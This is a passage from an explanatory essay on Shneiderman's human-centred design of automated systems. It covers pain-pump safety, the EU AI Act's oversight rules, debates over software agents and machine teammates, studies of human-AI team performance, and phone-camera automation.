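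Interlocks also depend on people giving them the right information. *Smart pumps and random safety audits in a Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a year of drug infusions in a unit for newborns, where software checked the doses staff programmed into the pumps. Staff tried to exceed an absolute limit 532 times in 20,680 infusions, nearly always with the sedative midazolam or the opioid fentanyl. But the unit ran 44,924 infusions that year, and staff recorded the drug's name in the safety program for only 46% of them. Without a name, the software presumably had no limit to check against.

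An override, the opposite of an interlock, lets a person take over from the machine. Shneiderman wants overrides wherever people have time to use them, as when firefighters take control of an elevator. A designer who includes both interlocks and overrides has to decide who may override what. For example, hospital pain pumps are locked so that only staff with the key can change the program, according to OpenAnesthesia's *PCA clinical advantages*.

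Audit trails help after something has gone wrong. Shneiderman models them on the flight data recorder, which investigators use to find out why an aircraft crashed. A good record can sometimes also let people reverse a mistake, though not a fatal one such as a patient's overdose. High-speed trading algorithms have caused crashes that cost billions of dollars within minutes, but market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs.

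Records are useful only if somebody reads them and can act on them. Shneiderman therefore asks organizations to review failures and near misses, invite staff to report problems, and publish what went wrong. He also wants outsiders such as regulators, insurers and auditors to check the organizations' work. Building all the right sensors into a machine is not enough to meet this part of the standard.

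### Settings that carry a person's intent

The owner of an active appliance controls it mainly by choosing its settings before it starts. Those settings have to reflect what the owner wants because nobody is watching while the machine runs, so Shneiderman applies the Prometheus Principles to appliances too.

A thermostat shows the room's temperature next to the setting, so residents know whether to raise or lower the setting. When they raise it, they hear the heating start or see a light, and later they see the temperature rise. After that, the thermostat works alone, turning the heating on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough.

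A thermostat's owner sets the result they want, such as 20°C, and the machine can measure whether it has reached that temperature. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. The owner of a simple dishwasher instead chooses a procedure, such as a long hot wash, and the machine stops on schedule even if food is still stuck to a pan. Some dishwashers have a sensor that measures how dirty the water is, which makes them more like a thermostat.

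Settings fail when people misunderstand them. Many people turn a thermostat far up to warm a room faster, although most heating systems produce heat at the same rate whatever the setting. In the 1990s Shneiderman gave the example of video recorders. They could record a future show, but their controls left owners doubting that they could program one to do so.

A wrong setting can also do more harm than a slip by someone steering a machine, because the machine keeps running on that setting. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* cites a study of 82,698 children who had surgery. Errors with pain pumps affected 0.19% of them, or about 155 children, and roughly 63% of these had an adverse outcome, such as vomiting or too little pain relief. Most of the errors happened because staff programmed the pump incorrectly.

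### Four types of control

In the 2022 article, Shneiderman describes four types of control that designers can give people. He calls them degree of control, shared control, time frames of control and evolution of control, and says that engineers may find others.

Degree of control means that people choose how much automated help they want, as when a driver decides whether to use automated parking. Shneiderman thinks this is a better guide for designers than the levels of automation, which are based on the assumption that a person loses control as the machine does more. Cruise control is a counterexample because it automates part of driving but helps drivers hold the speed they want.

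With shared control, the person and the machine do different parts of a job. In a navigation program, the user enters the start, destination, means of transport and departure time. Algorithms then suggest routes based on traffic, and the user might pick a shorter or more scenic one. Shneiderman divides driving in the same way, with people mostly choosing the route and speed, while cars can do much of the parking and sometimes keep to a lane unaided. He wants full human control around emergency vehicles, because a driver may have to follow a police officer's hand signals.

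Evolution of control refers to changes over years in who does a task. Early automatic transmissions performed poorly and took decades to become smoother and more efficient at changing gears than most drivers. Drivers gave up this task but can still take over on steep hills or icy roads. So a rule about who should do a task can go out of date as machines improve.

Shneiderman's time frames of control apply when a machine is in charge from moment to moment and people are in charge over a longer period.

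| Machine | What it controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Heating and cooling, minute by minute | Temperatures for the coming hours or days, and the switch from heating to cooling in summer |
| Mars rover | Avoiding obstacles, pointing its antenna and solar panels | Destinations, equipment failures and unexpected opportunities |
| Airliner | Engine functions, every millisecond | Flying the plane (minutes), changes to speed, altitude or flight plan (hours), and maintenance (weeks) |

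People can correctly describe the same device as automatic or controllable, depending on the period they have in mind. Over one minute, a thermostat is an active appliance because it runs the heating without anyone directing it, but over a winter it is more like a tool that a household uses to manage its comfort and bills.

Occasional human control is enough only if the machine can't do much damage between adjustments. If a thermostat malfunctions for ten minutes, the room gets a little cold and somebody changes the setting. A machine that can kill someone in ten minutes needs interlocks and testing to keep it safe between adjustments, however much control people have over the course of a day.

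### Four designs for a pain pump

Shneiderman's most detailed example is pain relief in hospitals. His four designs, one for each quadrant of his chart, are a fixed drip, an automatic dispenser, a pump with a trigger that the patient squeezes, and a pump that combines the trigger with sensors and a hospital control center. Doctors had already tried versions of most of what he describes before he wrote about it in 2020. The main danger in all four designs is that opioids such as morphine can slow a patient's breathing, sometimes fatally.

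The fixed drip, with little automation and little human control, delivers the same amount whether the patient is in severe pain or asleep. Some modern pumps combine a similar steady flow with doses that patients request. OpenAnesthesia warns that this flow continues even when the patient is sedated, and studies have linked it to more cases of dangerously slow breathing.

The automatic dispenser has more automation but no more human control, and it cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *From Patient-Controlled Analgesia to Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Patient-Controlled Analgesia*, found no reliable signal that a pump could use to time a dose before pain begins. They suggest looking for the bursts of nerve activity that follow an injury, if a wearable sensor could detect them.

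The pump with a trigger has high human control and little automation. Its two interlocks are the lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and the cap on the total over 1 to 4 hours. Under the lockout alone, the most doses a patient could get in an hour is 60 divided by the lockout in minutes:

- A 6-minute lockout allows 60 ÷ 6 = 10 doses.
- A 10-minute lockout allows 60 ÷ 10 = 6 doses.

According to Halliwell's *Patient-controlled analgesia*, the most common dose in clinical trials is 1 milligram, usually of morphine. At that dose, the lockout alone would allow 6 to 10 milligrams an hour, or 24 to 40 over four hours.

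The lockout gives each dose some time to work before the patient can receive another, but morphine acts slowly. According to Halliwell, its levels in the blood and brain even out with a half-life of two to three hours. A patient who pressed the trigger at every opportunity would receive many doses before the first had taken full effect, which is a good reason to have the longer limit as well.

In some hospitals, the cap on a patient-controlled pain pump's total dose is stricter than the lockout between presses. The pumps in *Ethnicity and OPRM variant independently predict pain perception and patient-controlled analgesia usage* gave 1 milligram of morphine per press with a five-minute lockout, which would allow 12 milligrams an hour, but a cap limited the total to 10. In *Artificial intelligent patient-controlled intravenous analgesia improves the outcomes of older patients*, the pumps gave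 1.5 milliliters per press with a ten-minute lockout, plus a background flow of 1.5 milliliters an hour. Constant pressing would have delivered 10.5 milliliters an hour, but the cap was 8. Few patients come close to such limits. *Acute Pain Management* reports that even uncomfortable patients may average only four presses an hour.

Human control makes a patient-controlled analgesia pump safer because the patient's condition regulates the dose. A patient who becomes drowsy from the drug is likely to stop pressing the button, as The Hospitalist points out, but this protection disappears if a relative or nurse presses it instead. UCSF's *Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA)* advises against giving the pump to anyone who cannot press the button independently.

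Patients also like having the trigger, though it relieves their pain only slightly better. Halliwell summarizes a review of 49 trials, with 3,412 patients, that compared these pumps with conventional opioid treatment, usually injections. Pain was about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale with the pump, and 80% of pump patients were satisfied, compared with 61% of those treated conventionally. Breathing problems were about equally common, at 2.3% with the pump and 2% without it. Halliwell suggests that the extra satisfaction may come from greater autonomy, which would support Shneiderman's view that people value control for itself.

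Shneiderman's preferred pump has high human control and high automation. Sng, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)*, tested a pump of this kind on 19 women after surgery at a hospital in Singapore. It worked as follows:

1. The patient pressed a button for 1 milligram of morphine.
2. The lockout started at seven minutes, and the pump lengthened or shortened it according to how often the patient successfully asked for a dose.
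3. Sensors measured the patient's pulse and the oxygen in her blood, which the pump averaged every 15 seconds. If either fell too low, or if the readings stopped, the pump paused.
4. If the readings had recovered by the end of the pause, the pump restarted with a longer lockout. Otherwise it raised an alarm.
5. If the readings became critical, the pump stopped giving doses until a doctor or nurse had examined the patient and restarted it.

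This is slightly less automated than Shneiderman's version, in which machine learning also chooses the size of the dose. All 19 patients were satisfied, and none had a serious breathing problem. But the pump paused for 14 of them and made an emergency stop for 10. Sng and colleagues acknowledge that faulty sensor signals could cause false alerts, and a false emergency stop leaves the patient without new doses until staff arrive. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the sensors made patients safer.

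The hospital control center in Shneiderman's design also exists. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary pumps are spread around the wards with no direct connection to medical staff, so an alarm may keep sounding while the patient becomes frightened. In 2018 their hospital in Xi'an, China, linked its pumps to a central server that monitors them, sends alarms to staff and keeps records. In late 2017, 16% of 1,612 surgical patients had moderate or severe pain, compared with about 1% of 6,191 in the first eight months of 2018.

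The wireless link may not explain all of this very large drop. The hospital compared two different periods, and staff may have paid more attention to pain when the new system arrived. At another Chinese hospital that introduced such a system, pain also fell, but nausea and vomiting rose slightly.

*A practical guide to acute pain management in children* recommends that staff use the pumps' records to divide the number of times a patient pressed the button by the number of doses delivered. Ideally the result is 1. If it is above 2, the patient may be in too much pain, the settings may be too strict, or the patient may have misunderstood what the button is for. Staff can't tell which from the number alone, so someone still has to talk to the patient.

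### A test for placing a new device

Shneiderman gives no procedure for deciding whether a new device should be a supertool or an active appliance. The four questions below are drawn from his examples and rules, but he does not propose them. They work best when applied to one task at a time, since a device may do several.

1. Could a person notice a problem and respond before it does harm? If not, the machine has to act alone.
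2. Will a setting chosen in advance still be right when the machine acts on it? If so, the machine can run unattended.
3. Can someone undo a mistake? If not, the device needs stricter interlocks and more testing, whichever kind it is.
4. Who knows the goal, and when? If a person can state it beforehand, a setting is enough. If the person only discovers it along the way, that person should steer.

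| Task | Time to react? | Setting stays right? | Reversible? | Who knows the goal? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing a photo | Yes | No | Yes, take another | The user, while looking | Supertool |
| Heating a room | Yes | Usually | Yes | The resident, beforehand | Active appliance |
| Washing dishes | Yes | Usually | Mostly | The owner, beforehand | Active appliance |
| Inflating an airbag | No | Yes | No | The engineers, beforehand | Active appliance |
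| Asking for pain relief | Yes | No | Only partly | The patient, at that moment | Supertool |
| Blocking an overdose | Often not | Usually | No | Medical staff, beforehand | Active appliance |

The pain pump appears twice because it does two jobs. Only the patient knows when the pain is bad, so the patient should control requests for pain relief. The patient may be too sleepy to notice an overdose, and the nurse may be in another room, so the machine should enforce the dose limits by itself. Sng and colleagues divided the work in much the same way.

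The test gives no good answer when people have no time to react and no setting will stay right, as when a self-driving car comes upon an accident scene at highway speed. Adding a human supervisor would not be enough, because they would have no time to act. The designers could slow the car down so that people have time to take over, or keep it off roads where this is likely to happen. The test also depends on designers judging honestly how predictable their machine is, and Shneiderman warns of programmers who expect too much of their own autonomous systems.

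### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, includes a rule on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include AI for purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI that protects people's safety in certain regulated products. The people who oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

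- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Much of Article 14 resembles Shneiderman's standard. People can understand and interpret a system only if it is comprehensible, and they can override or stop it only if it is controllable. The article also deals directly with reversibility, but it is less definite about time to react. Under Article 14, oversight should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and companies may build some of the measures into the machine. A company could use that flexibility for a system that acts too fast for a stop button to help.

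Human oversight under Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The organization using the system assigns people to oversee it, regardless of who knows the goal. For a pain pump, these would probably be hospital staff. The patient's trigger would not count as oversight, and a pump without one could still comply. Shneiderman's standard is stricter here because he also wants machines to give users what they are trying to get.

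Both approaches depend on people paying attention. Shneiderman lists fatigue, distraction and complacency among the dangers, and suggests using AI to keep operators alert. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original dates as August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027. Lawmakers postponed the rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order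 to comply were late.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, also narrowed which products count. AI in a product is a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only convenience, automation or better performance does not qualify. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, most of the Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the separate machinery rules, also from August 2028.

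Most household appliances will therefore probably never come under Article 14. AI that adjusts a dishwasher's cycle to the amount of dirt improves performance, and AI that decides which elevator car to send improves efficiency. AI that controlled the elevator's brakes could come under Article 14, because its purpose would be to keep passengers safe. So could a pain pump that used AI to prevent overdoses. If the pump also needed an outside safety assessment, as infusion pumps in Europe generally do, its manufacturer would have to comply with Article 14 from August 2, 2028.

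## The case for software agents and machine teammates

Shneiderman's design rules suit people who are willing to operate a machine, or at least to choose its settings. Some researchers think people are too busy for that. They want software agents that learn what their users like and act for them without waiting for instructions. Others want machine teammates that work alongside people. The two groups overlap, but they base their arguments on different problems, and Shneiderman has replied to both.

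### Too many tasks to steer

Pattie Maes, who directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, debated Shneiderman at two conferences in early 1997. A magazine published excerpts as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Maes said that a software agent differs from ordinary software in four ways: it knows its user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the user's interests change. She compared it to a travel agent who learns a client's preferences and then buys the client a ticket.

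Maes thought that the style of control Shneiderman defended no longer suited computing. Twenty years earlier, a computer held a limited number of files, each where its owner had put it, and nothing changed unless the owner changed it. The Web was enormous, disorganized and different every day. Most new users were consumers with no training, and they had more and more to keep track of. Overloaded people delegate, as professors do to their students, and Maes expected computer users to do the same. She didn't think better controls would remove the need to delegate, because she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it.

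Her laboratory had built several agents. Letizia tracked a person's Web browsing, inferred their interests, and searched ahead for links they might like. Kasbah bought and sold second-hand goods. The owner of a U2 album could set it to ask $12, accept no less than $9, sell within two months and keep the price high until near the deadline. Kasbah resembles an active appliance because the owner specifies the goal and limits and then leaves it to work. Letizia resembles one less because it has to infer what its user wants.

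Shneiderman had spoken first, giving examples of what people notice when they can see all their data. His group had plotted 4,700 young offenders on one screen, by age and by how long officials took to decide on their treatment. Odd lines appeared, which the researchers took for a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found a group of young people whom police had brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns.

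In his reply to Maes, Shneiderman pointed out that Firefly, a film and music recommender from her own company, had no visible agent on its website. Users clicked on choices. He conceded "half a point", accepting that software could adapt out of sight, as a car engine does, if the controls still behaved predictably. Maes agreed that the most successful agents were nearly invisible, and that people needed good controls so they could bypass an agent. She thought they differed partly because they studied different problems. His users were professionals with well-organized data, while hers were occasional visitors to the Web. She had also chosen uses where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong page, did little harm.

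At the second debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was taking pictures with it at the time, and most came out blurred because the camera focused on whatever was in the center of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining this. He suggested that the photographer might also be partly to blame, and that the manufacturer might be too, for making a camera that gave no proper feedback. The story supports his demand for feedback, but it also supports Maes, since the remedy was to improve the automation's display and nobody went back to focusing by hand.

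Maes and Shneiderman each predicted part of what followed their debate. Hundreds of millions of people now accept suggestions from programs that track their interests, as Maes expected, and they mostly do so by clicking on rows of pictures, as Shneiderman would have advised. Neither said much in the debate about whom an agent works for. A travel agent who steered clients to whichever hotel paid the most would be a bad agent, but a video site's recommendations serve the site as well as the viewer. Maes's argument for delegating is much weaker when the agent also serves someone other than its user.

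### Acting, asking or waiting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed combining the two approaches. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program may take the next step. Several of his twelve principles concern when the program should act. The decision should depend on how uncertain the user's goal is, what the user is paying attention to, and how much harm a wrong guess would do. The program should ask a question when the answer would resolve an important uncertainty, do less when the goal is unclear, and always let the user start or stop it directly. Other principles cover courtesy, remembering recent exchanges and continuing to learn.

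Horvitz tested these ideas on LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If it acted, it looked for a date and time in the text, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If it could not find an exact time, it displayed the most likely day, week or month instead.

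The choice between acting, asking and waiting depends on expected utility, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added up. Suppose the results have these values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utilities are:

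- Act: 1 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.8*p*
- Ask: 0.8 × *p* + 0.8 × (1 − *p*) = 0.8
- Wait: 0.2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.8*p*

| Probability | Act | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 | Wait |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.52 | Ask |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.28 | Act |

With these values, LookOut should wait below 25%, ask between 25% and 75%, and act above 75%. The thresholds depend on the situation. A user who is concentrating on something else will mind an unwanted calendar more, so the program should be surer before opening one. A user in a hurry loses more if the program doesn't help, so it should act even when it is less sure. If an unwanted action did serious damage, worth −9 on the same scale, the program would have to be 98% sure before acting without asking.

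In his 1990s paper on direct manipulation, Shneiderman had already warned that software that asked permission before adapting could still break people's concentration and annoy them. If the annoyance reduces the value of asking from 0.8 to 0.6, asking is never better than both acting and waiting, so the program should act above 50% and wait below it. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much harm interruptions and surprises do, which researchers can measure.

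Shneiderman also doubted that software could work out what people intend, and Horvitz's method depends on accurate probabilities. A program that assigns its guesses a 90% probability but is right only 60% of the time will act when it should have asked. Horvitz's partial answer was to let users set the values or the two thresholds. A program that acts on its own only within limits its user has chosen is close to Shneiderman's idea of an appliance, although most people would find it harder to choose a probability than a room temperature.

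### Stating a goal instead of its steps

Language models gave Maes's argument a new form. White (2023), in *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents*, describes a search as a tree. A large goal at the top, such as a vacation in Paris, divides into smaller tasks, such as finding a hotel, and then into single actions, such as typing a query or clicking a result. A traditional search engine can observe only the actions, so the person has to break the goal into queries, read the results and put the answers together. With an agent, the person can describe the vacation and leave this work to the software.

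White, a researcher at Microsoft, does not think this ends human control. People lose control of the queries and how the answer is written, but they can specify more of what they are trying to do. Like Shneiderman, he says designers should ensure human control while increasing automation. He also worries that people will learn less when they no longer read the sources, and that agents may favor answers that keep users engaged.

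Whether an agent should take over the steps depends on whether the person already knows what they want. Someone who needs the cheapest direct flight on Friday loses nothing by skipping the search. But someone planning a vacation may not know that they want a quiet neighborhood until they have looked at six hotels on busy streets. They discover their goal by working through the steps, and an agent that returns a finished itinerary takes away that chance. The agent could ask about noise first, but only if it guessed that noise would matter.

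White's advice on initiative is not entirely consistent. He writes that agents should collaborate by default and take control only with permission, but later suggests that they might act directly when they are fairly certain. The second is essentially Horvitz's upper threshold, and it leaves open whether a high probability can replace a person's permission.

### Ten challenges for a machine teammate

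An agent in Maes's sense mostly works while its user does something else, whereas a teammate works with the user on the same task at the same time, so the two have to coordinate. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) begins with what people do when they work together. They make what the paper calls a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. They can predict and direct one another, and they maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they all share.

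Common ground takes effort to keep up. During an army exercise that the researchers watched, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he telephoned to check. A machine that was really part of a team would have to do such things too. Klein and colleagues list ten requirements:

1. Enter into the Basic Compact, and warn the others if it can't do its part.
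2. Keep track of what the others intend and whether they are in difficulty.
3. Be predictable, and be able to predict the others.
4. Accept direction.
5. Make its own condition and intentions obvious.
6. Notice and interpret the others' signals, such as a pause or a faster pace.
7. Negotiate about goals when the situation changes.
8. Plan together with the others, treating every plan as provisional.
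9. Help direct everyone's attention to what matters.
10. Keep down the time and effort that coordination takes.

The ninth requirement shows why this is difficult. When ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft, the automation can correct for the imbalance without alerting the crew. They may learn of the problem only when the automation is close to its limit, and have to take over late and unprepared. A good copilot would mention that the plane was getting harder to hold level. Engineers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but this tends to be too early or too late.

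Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact, and that future agents might at best join a team as a young child or a novice does. Language models have since made some of the requirements easier to meet. A program can now discuss a goal in ordinary language, which few researchers expected in 2004. But to meet the first requirement, an agent must keep a commitment as well as discuss it.

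On adaptive software, supporters of machine teammates are closer to Shneiderman than to Maes. Klein and colleagues warn that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable, and that operators may hesitate to adjust to a system that keeps adjusting to them. In his book, Shneiderman cites their ten challenges as reasons for doubt, and asks whether designers can deliver a perfect teammate or will leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed". Klein and colleagues offered the list partly as cautionary tales, but also as a blueprint.

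### Interdependence

Other researchers reduced the requirements to a few properties that engineers can build. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named observability, which means users should be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability, which means they should be able to redirect it smoothly when they need to. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, added predictability and said people and robots should provide all three to each other. They wanted robots to behave less like teleoperated tools or independent automatons and more like interdependent teammates.

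Slides from IHMC (2017), the Florida institute where Johnson worked, define interdependence as the complementary relationships that the parties to a joint activity rely on to manage their dependencies. Some dependencies are required, because one party can't do its part without the other. Others are opportunistic, meaning that help isn't needed but would improve the result.

A robot sent to close a valve in a damaged power plant might be able to grip and turn it but often mistake one valve for another, while its operator can recognize the right valve on video but can't reach it. The operator has to see which valve the robot has picked, know what it is about to do, and be able to direct it to another. The robot, in turn, has to detect where the operator is pointing, predict the next command, and warn the operator if that command would make it fall over. A designer who asked only how autonomous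 the robot should be would miss most of these requirements.

Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and came first among 26 teams guiding simulated humanoid robots through disaster tasks. The result is encouraging, but it can't show how much of the win came from the method rather than the team's skill.

Observable, predictable and directable machines sound much like Shneiderman's comprehensible, predictable and controllable ones. The main addition is that the machine also observes, predicts and directs the person. Shneiderman rejects the word "teammate" for this, but he accepts some of the idea. A breathalyzer that stops a drunk driver from starting a car observes the driver and overrules them. A navigation program directs its user to the next turn. His interlocks and shared control allow machines to influence people within limits other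 people set, so a designer could follow Johnson's method and produce something Shneiderman would call a tele-bot.

In his book, Shneiderman says that users "should feel fine about describing their computers as teammates", and that designers can put proven features of teammate models into devices that people control. But he objects to designers starting from the metaphor.

### What Nass's experiments showed

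Some of the enthusiasm for machine teammates came from psychology. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested whether people would form a team with a computer by having 56 participants work on a problem with one. The researchers told some participants that they and the computer depended on each other for the result, and gave some a shared team identity with it. People who believed they were interdependent with the computer felt that they were on a team, considered its information better and friendlier, and changed their answers more to agree with it. The shared identity alone had no such effect.

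The experiment illustrates why Shneiderman calls it a fallacy to conclude from such responses that machines should be designed to be social. Feeling part of a team made people more willing to follow the computer whether or not it was right. That helps if the computer answers better than the person and does harm otherwise. A designer who wanted people to catch a machine's errors might have reason to avoid creating that feeling.

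Nass later became more skeptical. In a 2007 article, he and Victoria Groom argued that robots fail as teammates because they lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. Calling a robot a teammate encourages people to expect human abilities, and Groom and Nass warned, in a passage Shneiderman quotes, that when "expectations go unmet, a negative response is unavoidable." They reached this conclusion by comparing robots with research on human teams, not by running a trial. Their prediction applies to machines that fall short of expectations, so it becomes less persuasive as machines improve. Klein and colleagues could also reply that interdependence requires only good signals in both directions, not a sense of self.

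### Whether people and AI do better together

One argument for machine teammates is that people and machines should do better together than either could alone. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, call this complementarity. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) makes the same argument, describing machines as good at fast computation and recognizing patterns, and people as good at context, ethical judgment and coping with uncertainty.

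In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT published the largest test of this claim up to then, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined, which gave them 370 comparisons between the combination and whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

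The type of task made a difference. When people had to decide something, such as whether a review was fake, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. They did better by 0.19 when the task was to create something, such as text or images. But only about a tenth of the comparisons were of this kind, and the gain was not statistically significant.

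Another difference was who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Experiments on bird photographs and hotel reviews show both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
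| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who can identify birds can probably also tell when the AI is wrong about one, but people who are barely better than chance at detecting fake reviews can't spot the AI's mistakes, so they overrule good advice about as readily as bad. Explanations of the AI's answers made no significant difference on average, which is disappointing for Shneiderman and others who hope that comprehensible machines will solve this problem.

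In other respects the results favor Shneiderman's view over that of the supporters of teammates. The combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, so on average they made people more capable, as a supertool is supposed to do. On average they did not produce what supporters expect of a teammate, a result that neither the person nor the machine could reach alone. But most of the experiments tested a narrow arrangement, in which a program offered an answer and a person made the final decision, so they provide little evidence about a steerable tool such as a camera or a machine built to Johnson's design.

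The AI in those experiments is also old. Today's systems are better than people at many more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, adding a person to a decision will lower its accuracy more often than it did in 2023. Later reviews have not overturned the pattern. In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) reports the same split, with losses on judgment tasks and gains in creating content and formulating problems. Tong attributes the losses partly to people trusting machines too much or too little, and partly to people gradually losing their skills.

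Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, respond by assigning the AI a role according to how risky and complex the task is, rather than seeking a single best arrangement. The AI may work autonomously, assist a person, or act as an adversary that challenges the person's judgment. The last role is unusual because it fits neither a tool nor an agreeable teammate.

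*Human Tool* (2026) tests a more radical idea: the AI runs the job and calls on the person for input, much as an AI program calls on a search engine. This arrangement gave better results on travel planning and story writing than having people use the AI as a tool. Participants also rated it higher for supporting the collaboration, at 75 on average compared with 53. The story scores came from a language model, which may be biased toward stories that an AI had organized. The study also compared only two ways of combining people with AI, so it does not show whether either was better than the AI alone. Still, the ratings are awkward for Shneiderman, because people felt better supported when the machine directed the work.

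### Three points of disagreement

All of these writers want people to understand machines and be able to redirect them. In her closing slides in 1997, Maes called for user understanding and control, and Shneiderman said he could have written the slides. Their remaining disagreements are narrower than the labels "tool", "agent" and "teammate" suggest.

One disagreement is about whether people are still in control of heavily automated work if they choose the goal and can reject the result but take no part in the steps between. Shneiderman thinks good design can provide high levels of both human control and automation. Maes was willing to give up control over details if the job got done, and White thinks control shifts from the steps to the goal. The MIT results complicate all three views, because a person who keeps the final decision can make it worse.

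Shneiderman and Horvitz disagree about when a machine may act unasked. Shneiderman allows it where people have no time to respond, or where they have set the machine to do a fixed job. Horvitz would allow it whenever the expected benefit is high enough, which covers far more cases and depends on the machine's estimate of what someone wants. Maes limited her agents to tasks where mistakes would do little harm. Horvitz's weighing of expected benefit and harm supports that restriction, but a developer can easily abandon it as the software improves.

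The last disagreement is about what AI agents are. Shneiderman expects future technologies to be supertools and active appliances rather than teammates, partners and collaborators, and he thinks that talk of autonomous agents hides the people responsible. Supporters of machine teammates see agents as parties to joint work who are obliged to signal and cooperate. Maes saw them as software that people delegate tasks to. An AI agent that accepts a goal in a sentence and chooses its own steps is like a tool in taking instructions and like an appliance in running unattended. Unlike a dishwasher, though, it may have to work out what the job is.

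## Cameras and surgical robots: does heavy automation leave the person in control?

Shneiderman thinks people can hand a machine most of the work and still be in control of it. His two best-known examples are the phone camera, a supertool, and the da Vinci surgical robot, a tele-bot. Software is involved in nearly everything these machines do, yet hardly anyone would credit the phone with a good photograph or the robot with a successful operation. Shneiderman approvingly quotes the da Vinci's maker, Intuitive Surgical, which tells the public that "Robots don't perform surgery". How strongly the examples support him depends on which choices the software makes.

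### Between the button and the picture

A phone camera starts working before anyone presses the button. As Shneiderman describes it, the screen shows the picture the user would get by pressing now, and the image changes smoothly as they move or zoom. Phones differ in the details, but the work usually divides as follows:

| Stage | What the phone does | What the user can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Shows a live image | Where to point, how far to zoom, which mode to use |
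| Focus | Picks a subject and adjusts the lens until it is sharp | A different subject, by touching it on the screen |
| Exposure | Sets how long the sensor collects light and how much to amplify the signal | A lighter or darker picture, flash on or off |
| Shake removal | Moves the lens or shifts the image to cancel the hand's movement | Little, apart from holding the phone still |
| Capture | Takes several frames in quick succession | The moment to press |
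| Merging | Lines up the frames and combines them | Little, apart from switching off a mode |
| Noise removal | Smooths out random specks and sharpens edges | Little, apart from switching off a mode |
| Editing | Displays the result | Cropping, brightness, filters, or another try |

Merging frames is the main reason a phone with a tiny lens can take good pictures in poor light. Each frame contains random specks, called noise, which fall in different places in each one, while the scene stays the same. Averaging *n* frames reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*, so ten frames reduce it by a factor of about 3.2. Merging also helps with scenes that are partly bright and partly dark, because the software can take the sky from a short exposure and the shadows from a longer one.

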